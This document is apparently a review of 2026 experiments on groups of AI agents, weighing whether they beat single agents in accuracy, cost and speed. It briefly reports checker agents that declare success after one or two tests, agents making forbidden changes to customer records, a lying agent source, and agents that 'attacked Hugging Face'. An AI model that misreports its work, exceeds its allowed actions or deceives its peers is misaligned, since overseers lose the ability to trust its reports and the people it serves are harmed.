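Ordinary discussion did worse because agents mostly told each other their conclusions. Each conclusion rested on a quarter of the decisive facts, and the agents who read it adopted it without seeing those facts. In one case, an argument attached to the facts misled even an agent that had all of them. The practical advice is to have agents share their evidence before their opinions. This was easier in the experiment than it would be in real work, because the facts came as ready-made sentences and software rejected any forwarded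 line that wasn't one of them. The agents didn't have to work out which of the many things they knew might matter.

Pappu and colleagues found another remedy using a version of the student president exercise in which each agent knew the hidden facts about one candidate. Telling the agents which of them knew about each candidate reduced the group's error from 5.0 to 3.8. A single agent with all the facts had an error of 2.6. Psychologists have found that the same hint helps people.

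Hidden profiles are still difficult for leading models without such help. In August 2026, Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and ran 400 discussions for each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. So it makes sense to split the facts among several agents only when one agent can't be given them all, for example because the material is too long or some of it is confidential.

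Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would not solve the problem, because they would then be easier to deceive. In a separate experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 again did best, choosing correctly about 85% of the time even when that source lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The same model was therefore best at both listening to a lone expert and resisting a lone saboteur, which is some evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two.

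He and colleagues also beat pass@n on questions whose answers were spread across many documents. Any agent could open any document, but each could take only 12 actions, too few to read everything relevant. Four agents left to organise themselves answered 20% of the questions. When a designer assigned each of three agents a share of the reading and had a fourth combine their findings, they answered 93%, 76 points above pass@n. Much of that margin comes from the limit on actions. The researchers kept only questions that an agent could answer after reading all the relevant documents but almost never within the limit, so one agent with four times as many actions would be a more informative comparison.

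### Agents that organise themselves

He and colleagues next tested whether identical agents would find a good way to share facts if nobody assigned them roles. Each of four agents could read only one message but could give this right to another agent. One agent could therefore become a hub by collecting enough reading rights to see every fact.

Copies of Qwen3.8-27B that began with identical instructions formed a hub in about a third of the runs. Allowing transfers raised their accuracy from 50% to 68%, and adding a planning round before the start raised it to 82%. With transfers alone, the group scored 12 points below pass@n, and with planning it did not reliably exceed pass@n. The group without a planning round used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, about twice as many as a group with a hub chosen in advance, which scored 86%. Self-organising groups used about two thirds of their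 tokens on waiting and negotiating.

The ability also seems rare. Four of the other five models never formed a hub, and the fifth, gpt-oss-120b, did so in fewer than 5% of runs. The 27B model did better when it first read the rules and wrote instructions for its own group. Those instructions described a hub, and groups that followed them were right 88% of the time at less than half the cost.

### Training a group on its own discussions

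Training can also teach agents to share facts. He et al. had groups of agents discuss 501 hidden-profile problems and kept the opening messages in which an agent stated all its private facts and took no side. They trained the model on those messages, without telling it which answers were right, then repeated the process with the trained model.

On 196 new problems, groups of the 9B model started 25 points below the pass@n of the original model. After one round of training they were 3 points below it, and after two rounds they were 16 points above it. A control group, whose second round of training used messages from the untrained model, remained 3 points below. The agents seem to have learned to work together, not just to reason better. In a related run, an agent's accuracy when given all the facts stayed at 93% after the first round of training, while the group's accuracy on problems that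 agents could already solve alone rose by 18 points.

The lesson may be narrow, because the filter rewarded exactly the behaviour that hidden profiles require. On planning problems, where the agents all saw the same task, four rounds of training raised the group's score from 61% to 95%. But single agents also improved, from 42% to 77%, and the researchers had no comparison with agents trained on their own separate work. Some of the gain came from fewer responses reaching the length limit.

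Training is harder when nobody can check individual messages and only the group's final result is scored. He et al. studied this using groups of agents, all running a 4B model, that searched technical documentation for passages that contradict each other. Before training, 33% of the contradictions that a group of four agents reported were real. Rewarding each agent for its own success reduced this to 12%, and giving every agent the group's score reduced it to 15%. Both rewards led agents to report more doubtful cases.

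The researchers then rewarded each agent with its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of a member's contribution to a group's result. It is the average change in the group's score when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join. Agents that report the same real contradiction split the credit for it, while an agent that reports a false one is penalized. With this reward, 58% of the reported contradictions were real. The group still found only 9% of the real contradictions in the documents, up from 6%.

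### Creative work

Open-ended work has no right answer to vote on, so discussion serves a different purpose. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,541 ideas from groups of three or six AI agents with 341 from groups of people. The groups worked on problems ranging from plastic waste to an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from, and its creativity score was the product of the two ratings.

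The AI groups scored 0.297 on average and the human groups 0.151. The AI groups' ideas were much more novel and about equally useful. Most of this lead doesn't come from working in groups, though, because single agents also beat the human groups easily:

| | Single agent | Best type of group | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.151 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.151 |
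| o3, high reasoning effort | 0.306 | 0.345 | 0.151 |

By these figures, a single agent already achieved about 70% to 80% of the best groups' lead over people. The rest is a real improvement over a single attempt, but Hu and colleagues chose the best type of group after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison in the groups' favor. They also did not let a single agent write several ideas and submit the best one, which would be the natural comparison at equal budget.

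Comparing the groups with each other gives better evidence about discussion. Some groups only wrote and rated ideas, while others then discussed them. The most effective procedure for GPT-4.1 had agents repeatedly propose a new idea and compare it with the existing ones. It scored 45% higher than writing and rating alone, partly because groups that only wrote and rated ideas did worse than a single agent. For o3 with high reasoning effort, the same procedure added only 6.5%. The effect of discussion remained after adjusting for the number of tokens, so extra writing doesn't seem to explain it.

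Models that reason at length before answering may already do some of what a discussion does, by proposing and criticising ideas internally. If so, discussion should add less to the creative work of newer models. Groups of six were no more creative than groups of three. Giving the agents different personalities made their ideas more useful but less novel, with no overall gain. Among both people and AI agents, discussions that covered many themes were more creative than those that refined a single one.

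## When does dividing the work among agents help?

An orchestrator gives each agent part of a task, whereas in a group discussion every agent works on the whole task. Dividing the work helps most when the parts are independent and together contain more material than one agent can handle well. It usually makes results worse when each step builds on the last. Reports of success tend not to distinguish between different gains. A group may give better answers with the same amount of computation, give equally good answers sooner, or give better answers only because it uses more computation.

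### How an orchestrator works

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, describes the usual procedure:

1. The orchestrator splits the request into parts. It might divide a study of market trends into one part on Asia and one on Europe.
2. It starts a helper for each part, with its own instructions and tools. Each helper has a separate context, meaning the text that the model can see while it works.
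3. The helpers work, often at the same time, and return short summaries of what they found.
4. The orchestrator combines the summaries into one result, sometimes after another agent has checked them.

Giving agents separate contexts is useful because a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant text accumulates in its context. Suppose a customer-service agent needs to look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history may add more than 2,000 tokens, almost none of them relevant to the fault. A second agent can read the history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

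Helpers can also specialise. An agent with more than about 20 tools often picks the wrong one, so several helpers with a few tools each may make fewer mistakes. Another common helper is a separate checker, which needs to know only what the result should do, not how the other agents produced it. But Anthropic warns that checkers often declare success after running one or two tests.

The main drawback is that each agent has no information about the others' work beyond what they pass on. When Anthropic divided software development among a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the information each task requires. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the information about how the feature should behave.

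Groups of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because several agents read the same background. They often take longer too, and Anthropic describes the main benefit of parallel work as thoroughness, not speed. Its guide is based on experience and gives few measurements, but the advice to start with a single agent is credible because Anthropic charges by the token and would earn more if customers used groups.

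### How much time can a group save?

Amdahl's law, a result from computer science, sets an upper limit on the time a group can save. Suppose a task takes one agent an hour, and a share p of the work can run in parallel. With s agents, that share takes p/s hours, while the rest still takes 1 − p hours. This gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of a task can run in parallel, ten agents finish it 3.6 times as fast as one. Adding more agents can never make the work more than 5 times as fast, because the other 20% still takes a fifth of the original time.

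The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. If messages and merging added 1% of the original time for each agent, ten agents would be only 2.6 times as fast as one, and twenty would be slower than ten.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of AI agents obey this law. The results here come from the March preprint; *PNAS* published a version in November 2026. Groups of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 worked on programming projects with 20 subtasks each. In the most parallel projects, 18 subtasks were independent of one another, while in the most serial ones, 16 depended on each other. The researchers set p at 90% for the parallel projects and 20% for the serial ones, so under the law five agents can be at most 3.6 and 1.2 times as fast as one, respectively.

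When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, groups gained most on parallel projects and almost nothing on serial ones, as expected. On serial projects, they finished only 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens. In a second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and coordinated by sending messages.

| | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose subtasks |
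|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Groups that organised themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work, and started subtasks whose prerequisites were not ready. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one had not begun.

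This comparison makes central control look better than it is. Mieczkowski and colleagues divided the work themselves instead of using an orchestrator, and they knew which subtasks depended on which. A real orchestrator needs time and tokens to plan, and its plan may be wrong.

### When does division improve the answers?

The most systematic evidence on quality comes from *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their work on scaling agent systems. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent agents, a group discussion, an orchestrator with helpers, and a hybrid in which the helpers can also write to each other.

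They tested these five structures with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. In the main comparison, all the agents in a group ran the same model, so the baseline is a single agent running that model. The table shows the single agent's average score and how much higher or lower two of the group structures scored.

| | Single agent | Orchestrator | Independent agents |
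|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70.0% loss on planning is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Discussion did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and group structures was −0.3%.

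The agents' records suggest why the results differ so much. On a question about a merger, an orchestrator could have one helper read the news, another study company filings and a third assess the effect on operations, without any of them waiting for the others. In the planning task, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks of the stone into place, and craft the wall. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did work that needed a separate step.

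Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2 times in groups of independent agents and 4.4 times in groups with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks failed rose much less. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, groups with an orchestrator 53.7%, and independent agents 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. The estimates also provide little evidence about voting, because the independent groups did not vote.

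Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt, but the budgets were still unequal. They report 3.1 times as many successes per token for single agents as for groups with an orchestrator, even though the two had almost the same success rate. The groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens of some kind, probably in reading. Their losses on planning are more striking given this extra computation, which could also explain part of their gain on financial analysis.

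### Do groups stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues conclude that more agents are unlikely to help once a single agent scores above about 45%. The number comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 configurations. The main terms for the number of agents amount to

(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × N

where P is the single agent's score and N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both on standardised scales. The bracket is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that score the equation predicts that more agents help, and above it that they hurt.

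Reporting the threshold as a single number hides how uncertain it is. The threshold depends on the first coefficient, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark. The tendency of systems to score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher remains significant, but that is a different and less surprising claim.

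The equation also explains only about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of coordination add very little. The full equation picked the best structure in 87% of held-out configurations, but those came from the same six benchmarks.

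The 45% rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. This is weaker support than it seems, because both benchmarks in that check were among the six used to fit the equation. Each score also came from only 20 tasks, and the check compared the single agent with whichever of the four groups did best. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

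There is also a statistical trap, which Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, describe. The gain from a group is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent happens to get lucky, its score goes up and the measured gain goes down, which creates a negative relation between the two even if ability has no effect on the gain. Let λ be the share of the variance in single-agent scores that reflects real differences, and let β be the true slope of the gain against ability. With independent errors, the measured slope tends towards

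λβ − (1 − λ)

Suppose true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance error from testing 20 tasks has a standard deviation of 11 points. Then λ is about 0.77, and a true slope of zero appears as −0.23. The gain from using a group would seem to shrink by about a quarter of a point for every extra point the single agent scores. Yang and Shi avoid this error by measuring a model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain.

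### Agents that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, where agents handle airline, retail and telecom requests from a customer played by another model. The group had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a helper that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. All three ran the same model, and Yang and Shi compared the group with a single agent running that model.

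The group's token limit per conversation was four times the single agent's 75th-percentile use. Yang and Shi chose this limit because no single-agent conversation in their calibration runs had needed more. The groups typically wrote about three to six times as many tokens as the single agents, so the budget favoured the group.

The group nevertheless lost in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss across the 12 combinations in the main analysis was 28 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3% of telecom requests alone and 10.7% in a group.

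Only two of the single agents scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a group should help. Both groups lost:

| Telecom requests solved | Single agent | Group | Group without a token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

The rule was right about all ten combinations above 45%, but so was the simpler prediction that the single agent always wins. Removing the token limit let one group match its single agent, but the group used 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

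Conversations that ended because the group ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. Work done through conversation may also be hard to divide, because customers reveal what they want gradually and an orchestrator can't plan all the parts at the start. The extra agents also didn't noticeably prevent forbidden or unnecessary changes to the records. Single agents made such changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and groups in 43, a difference that could be due to chance.

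The group had a serious design flaw, however. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist or gave the wrong details. When the orchestrator ordered a change to records, the helper carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a trial of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the improved design.

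A single agent was also tested with the same routine of planning and reviewing and the same token limit as the group. Using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved 36.0% of telecom requests, compared with 12.0% for the group. The routine therefore did not cause the group's low score. But the single agent could see the tools, so its lead combines the effects of keeping the work together and knowing what the tools do.

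The experiment is good evidence against applying the 45% rule to customer service without testing it there. It is weaker evidence against groups in general, since it covers one flawed design and only two cases below the threshold. The results also depend on which model simulates the customer. The group running GPT-5 nano on airline requests tied with its single agent, but beat it by 10 points when a different model played the customer.

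### Better answers on an equal budget

Other controlled comparisons tend to favour single agents. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared a single agent with six kinds of group on ten benchmarks, using the same tools and model (GPT-4.1) for all of them. One kind of group scored within the margin of error of the single agent. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than the single agent and cost more. Yang and Shi also cite an experiment by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied for best at every reasoning-token budget except the smallest.

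*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) reports a clear exception. Its groups of agents learned how to assign roles, when to talk and what to share, instead of following a fixed plan. They learned this from only 15 mathematics problems in one setting and 25 graduate-level knowledge questions in another, and the strategies carried over to new benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and physics benchmarks.

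| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best member | 48.8% |
| Best member with as much computation as the group | 58.7% |
| At least one member right alone | 59.0% |
| Self-organising group | 66.7% |

The group outscores its best member by 17.9 points. Extra computation alone would give the best member 9.9 of those points, which leaves 8.0 attributable to how the group is organised. The group's score also exceeds the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly alone, so the members must have answered some questions correctly together that none had answered correctly alone. This doesn't show that the group would reach the top of the equal-budget ladder, because more separate attempts could raise that share.

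Across eight benchmarks, groups gained more over their best member on those where they were better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect (a rank correlation of 0.90). Human groups also gain more when a correct answer can be shown to be correct. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) likewise found large gains from communication on tasks with clear feedback, but they warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited.

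### Better, faster or just more expensive?

Developers also care about money and time, which scores don't measure. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) measured score, cost and time on 50 web applications that agents had to build from a written specification. A lead agent could use up to five helpers at once. The score was the share of tests that the finished application passed.

| | Score: single agent → group | Cost per application | Median time |
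|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12 → 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38 → 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20 → 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 75 → 174 minutes |

Groups cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the first difference in score, a gain of 7.3 points, is statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. Each setup ran only once, though, so another run could give somewhat different scores.

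Even that gain may not show that a group makes better use of money. The group scored 84.9% at a price of $3.07. A straight line between the costs and scores of Sol's two single agents gives about 83.5% at that price, so a single agent that reasoned for longer might have done about as well for the same money. This is a rough estimate, because Vals AI did not test a single agent at that price. The group has a clearer advantage in time, since it took 12 minutes while Sol's single agent at maximum effort took 38.

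At maximum effort, Sol's group saved about ten minutes but cost 1.8 times as much, with no reliable change in quality, which can be worthwhile for someone in a hurry. At medium effort, Opus's group was slower and more expensive than its single agent, and its results were no better. At maximum effort, the Opus group got the highest score in the table, but a single Opus agent at medium effort came within 2 points of it for a thirtieth of the price.

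The two models also divided the work differently. Sol's lead agent handed out parts of the application within the first few minutes, and the helpers worked in parallel. Opus's lead usually began by writing a shared description of how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the one before, which limits the time a group can save (Amdahl's law). Much of the extra cost came from rereading. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while the single agent read 55 million.

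### Dividing a mathematical proof

Mathematics seems a promising field for orchestrators because long proofs consist of smaller results, called lemmas. But if the plan for a proof is wrong, working on its parts won't help. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system built to deal with this problem. Its agents write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

When earlier systems failed to prove a lemma, they usually split it into easier ones, which is wasted effort if the lemma is false. In Maestro, an agent that fails reports the reason to an orchestrator that sees the whole proof. The orchestrator can then give the agent a hint, correct the lemma, or abandon that part of the plan and try another.

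With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 recent research theorems, while Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, proved 19 with the same model. Lean checked the proofs by computer, so the extra ones are not convincing mistakes. But the scores alone don't show whether the gain came from better organisation or more computation. An equal-budget comparison would let Claude Code work for longer or make several attempts, with Lean picking out any proof that succeeds.

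The same question arises for Lattimer and colleagues' prover, which explores several ideas before a team checks the promising answers. It solved 18 of 23 hard problems (78%), while a team of four solved 13 (57%) and independent agents solved 8 (35%).

The prover's lead of ten problems over independent agents would be hard to explain by chance. The team's lead of five could more easily be chance. Even if the team solved every problem that the independent agents solved, equally good methods would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. As with Maestro, success rates alone can't show how much of the improvement the same computation would have produced without the organisation. Lattimer and colleagues also compared arranging the same ten agents as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and gained up to 13 points.

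### Several small models against a large one

A developer may also want to replace one large model with several small ones. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that a small orchestrator model with a few small, specialised helpers consistently beat much larger single models. The tasks resembled those in GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and the large models also had tools.

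The baseline here is a larger model, not the group's best member. A group that beats the larger model is useful if it's cheaper to run, but this result doesn't show that the small models gained from working together. Testing that would require comparing the group with a single small agent that has the same tools and as much computation as the whole group.

The evidence is also mixed on where to put the strongest model. In the GAIA-style tests, performance depended mainly on the orchestrator, and letting the helpers reason at length helped little or made results worse. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research. In all three model families they tested, groups with strong helpers and a weak orchestrator beat groups with a strong orchestrator and weak helpers. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong helpers scored 42%, while a group made up entirely of the strong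 model scored 32%.

The tasks may explain the difference. A strong orchestrator should matter most when the hard part is deciding what to do, and strong helpers should matter most when the hard part is finding or understanding the material. Neither experiment tested this directly, so a developer who can afford only one strong model should try it in both roles.

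## How far does ability grow with very many agents?

Most controlled experiments on AI groups have used fewer than ten agents. In 2026, AI companies described groups of dozens to thousands of agents, which found hundreds of software flaws and solved a famous problem in mathematics. None reported what the same agents would have achieved without communicating, given the same freedom and number of tokens, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from working as a group.

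### Wider search and new skill

A large group of agents can succeed by searching more widely, because more attempts make it more likely that at least one agent finds the answer. It can also succeed by gaining a new ability, when agents combine partial results into an answer that agents working separately would almost never reach.

The gains from wider search depend on how the at-least-one-correct rate rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a checker can recognise right answers, and a set of problems includes ten that an agent solves 10% of the time, ten that it solves 1% of the time, ten at 0.1%, and so on. With ten independent attempts at each problem, the agents solve about 8 problems in total. With 100 attempts they solve about 17, and with 1,000 about 27. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about ten problems, so each further ten problems takes about ten times as many additional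 attempts as the previous ten.

A problem that an agent has no chance of solving stays unsolved however many such agents try it independently. The clearest sign of new skill would be a group that solves such problems, or one whose success rate exceeds the chance that at least one independent attempt is correct, given the same total budget.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic told 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. They could talk on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this group with independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code. Both sets of agents used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

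| | Communicating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens written | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in the core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws but wrote about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token.

Much of that remaining lead comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, while the group could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. For flaws inside the core, Anthropic calls the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The group still does better in the last row of the table, even though that row counts all the tokens it spent outside the core. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so a difference of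 that size could be due to chance.

The result therefore shows that a large group can keep finding real flaws when nobody tells it where to look, but not that communication made the agents better at finding them. Testing that would require giving 45 agents without a forum the same 27 million tokens and the same freedom to search anywhere. Even then, counting only the tokens that agents write would favor the group with the forum, because the tokens its agents read there would not be counted.

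A forum could help by stopping agents from searching the same code. Suppose each of 45 agents can search 1/45 of the code. They cover all of it if they divide it perfectly, but on average only 1 − (44/45)^45, or 64%, if each picks a part at random. Dividing the code would therefore let them find up to 57% more flaws. The benefit is much smaller when there is far more code than the agents can search. If each can search only 1/450, random choices cover 9.5% of the code on average and a perfect division covers 10%.

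The group found new flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that many remained. In that case, avoiding overlap would matter little if independent agents spread out at random, but more if they all searched the same places, as copies of one model often do.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. That may be true, but those 12 were more than half of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, and two runs of the same method might not have overlapped any more. The best hint of new skill is that the agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, though nobody measured how many extra flaws they found as a result.

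A second group, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 41 flaws. The commentary *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports that independent Opus agents found 14, with 3 flaws in common. Mythos Preview found 1.5 times as many flaws as Opus when the agents worked independently, but 6.5 times as many when they worked in a group. Stronger models may make better use of a group, though these totals aren't adjusted for differences in token use.

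### Building a game together

Agents looking for flaws hardly depend on one another, since a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also tried a task in which agents do depend on one another. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository.

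Agents propose changes to the shared code by opening pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell most steeply for the two oldest models. In groups of 80, agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents then abandoned them.

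Adding agents may hurt a group's performance because each agent's change can conflict with more changes by others. Suppose any two agents' changes have a 1% chance of conflicting. A change then avoids every conflict 91% of the time in a group of 10, but only 45% of the time in a group of 80. A larger group therefore needs a way to resolve conflicts or make them rarer.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview made them rarer by hardly working together. They merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the average proportion of code that other agents wrote in an agent's files, with more weight on files in which the agent wrote a larger share itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, so a few small edits to other agents' files barely raise the score.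 Only Sonnet 5 combined a relatively high score with a high rate of merging.

All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and their need for human direction. Merging measures how smoothly agents work, but a group can merge every change and still produce a bad game. The experiment also had no single agent building the same game, so it can't show whether any group beat its best member.

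### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive result from a large group concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it by computer.

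OpenAI has published an outline of how the agents worked:

1. Staff divided the agents into groups and told some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it. Agents could send messages within their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Other groups worked on easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). They proved that these fluids can break down even with no outside force.
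3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had this help.
5. When a further trained version of the model became available during the run, staff switched the agents to it.

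The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If these totals came from 10,000 agents working the whole time, each agent sent about three messages an hour. The agents therefore seem to have spent most of their effort on their own reasoning. The messages can still be important, since one that contains a key step can save thousands of agents from having to find it themselves.

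No public comparison isolates what the group contributed. OpenAI reports no result for one agent working longer, for a smaller group on the same problem, or for 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. There are several other possible reasons for the success:

- The model was new and, by the company's account, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".
- The budget was enormous. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).
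- Several groups worked on the problem, and only one had to succeed. This is wider search, with groups instead of single agents making the attempts.
- People chose which problems to pursue and which ideas to pass on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Some of the relevant knowledge may also have come from outside. The effort began after staff heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. They later traced the rumour to work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it was released. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

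The best evidence of new skill is that other groups started from one group's Euler solution. But staff passed that solution on, and they could have given it to agents that never exchanged a message. The people and the agents share the credit, and nobody knows how much belongs to each.

Repeating the Navier–Stokes run with no messages between agents would be very expensive. The Euler problem would be a cheaper test, since 100 agents working for 50 hours use less than 1% of the agent time that 10,000 use in 88 hours. The test would compare agents that can communicate with agents that can't, giving both groups the same model and number of tokens. Repeating it several times would show whether the communicating agents solve the problem more often or only sooner.

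In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident as outsiders in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that about 1,200 communicating agents reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with long runs. They did not have a controlled comparison to test this.

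### Do more agents bring ability or only speed?

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mainly makes work faster, and that on harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam is arguing against forecasts that millions or billions of AI researchers working in parallel will improve AI so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability.

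Naam points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If every doubling of tokens increases the number of experiments by the same percentage, that increase is about 7%. This is weak evidence about groups of agents, because researchers use tokens for many things besides starting experiments, and a shortage of computer chips could limit experiments however many agents are available. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than one would like.

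The controlled measurements mostly support Naam. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, going from 2 to 30 voting copies of a model added about one percentage point. Amdahl's law limits even the gain in speed. Returns from wider search diminish steeply on hard problems, as the example of ten problems at each level of difficulty shows.

The steady rate of finds in the flaw search is a weak counterexample. The 45 agents kept finding flaws as they spent more tokens, but this doesn't show that 90 agents would find twice as many. Finding more flaws also doesn't show that the agents can find harder ones.

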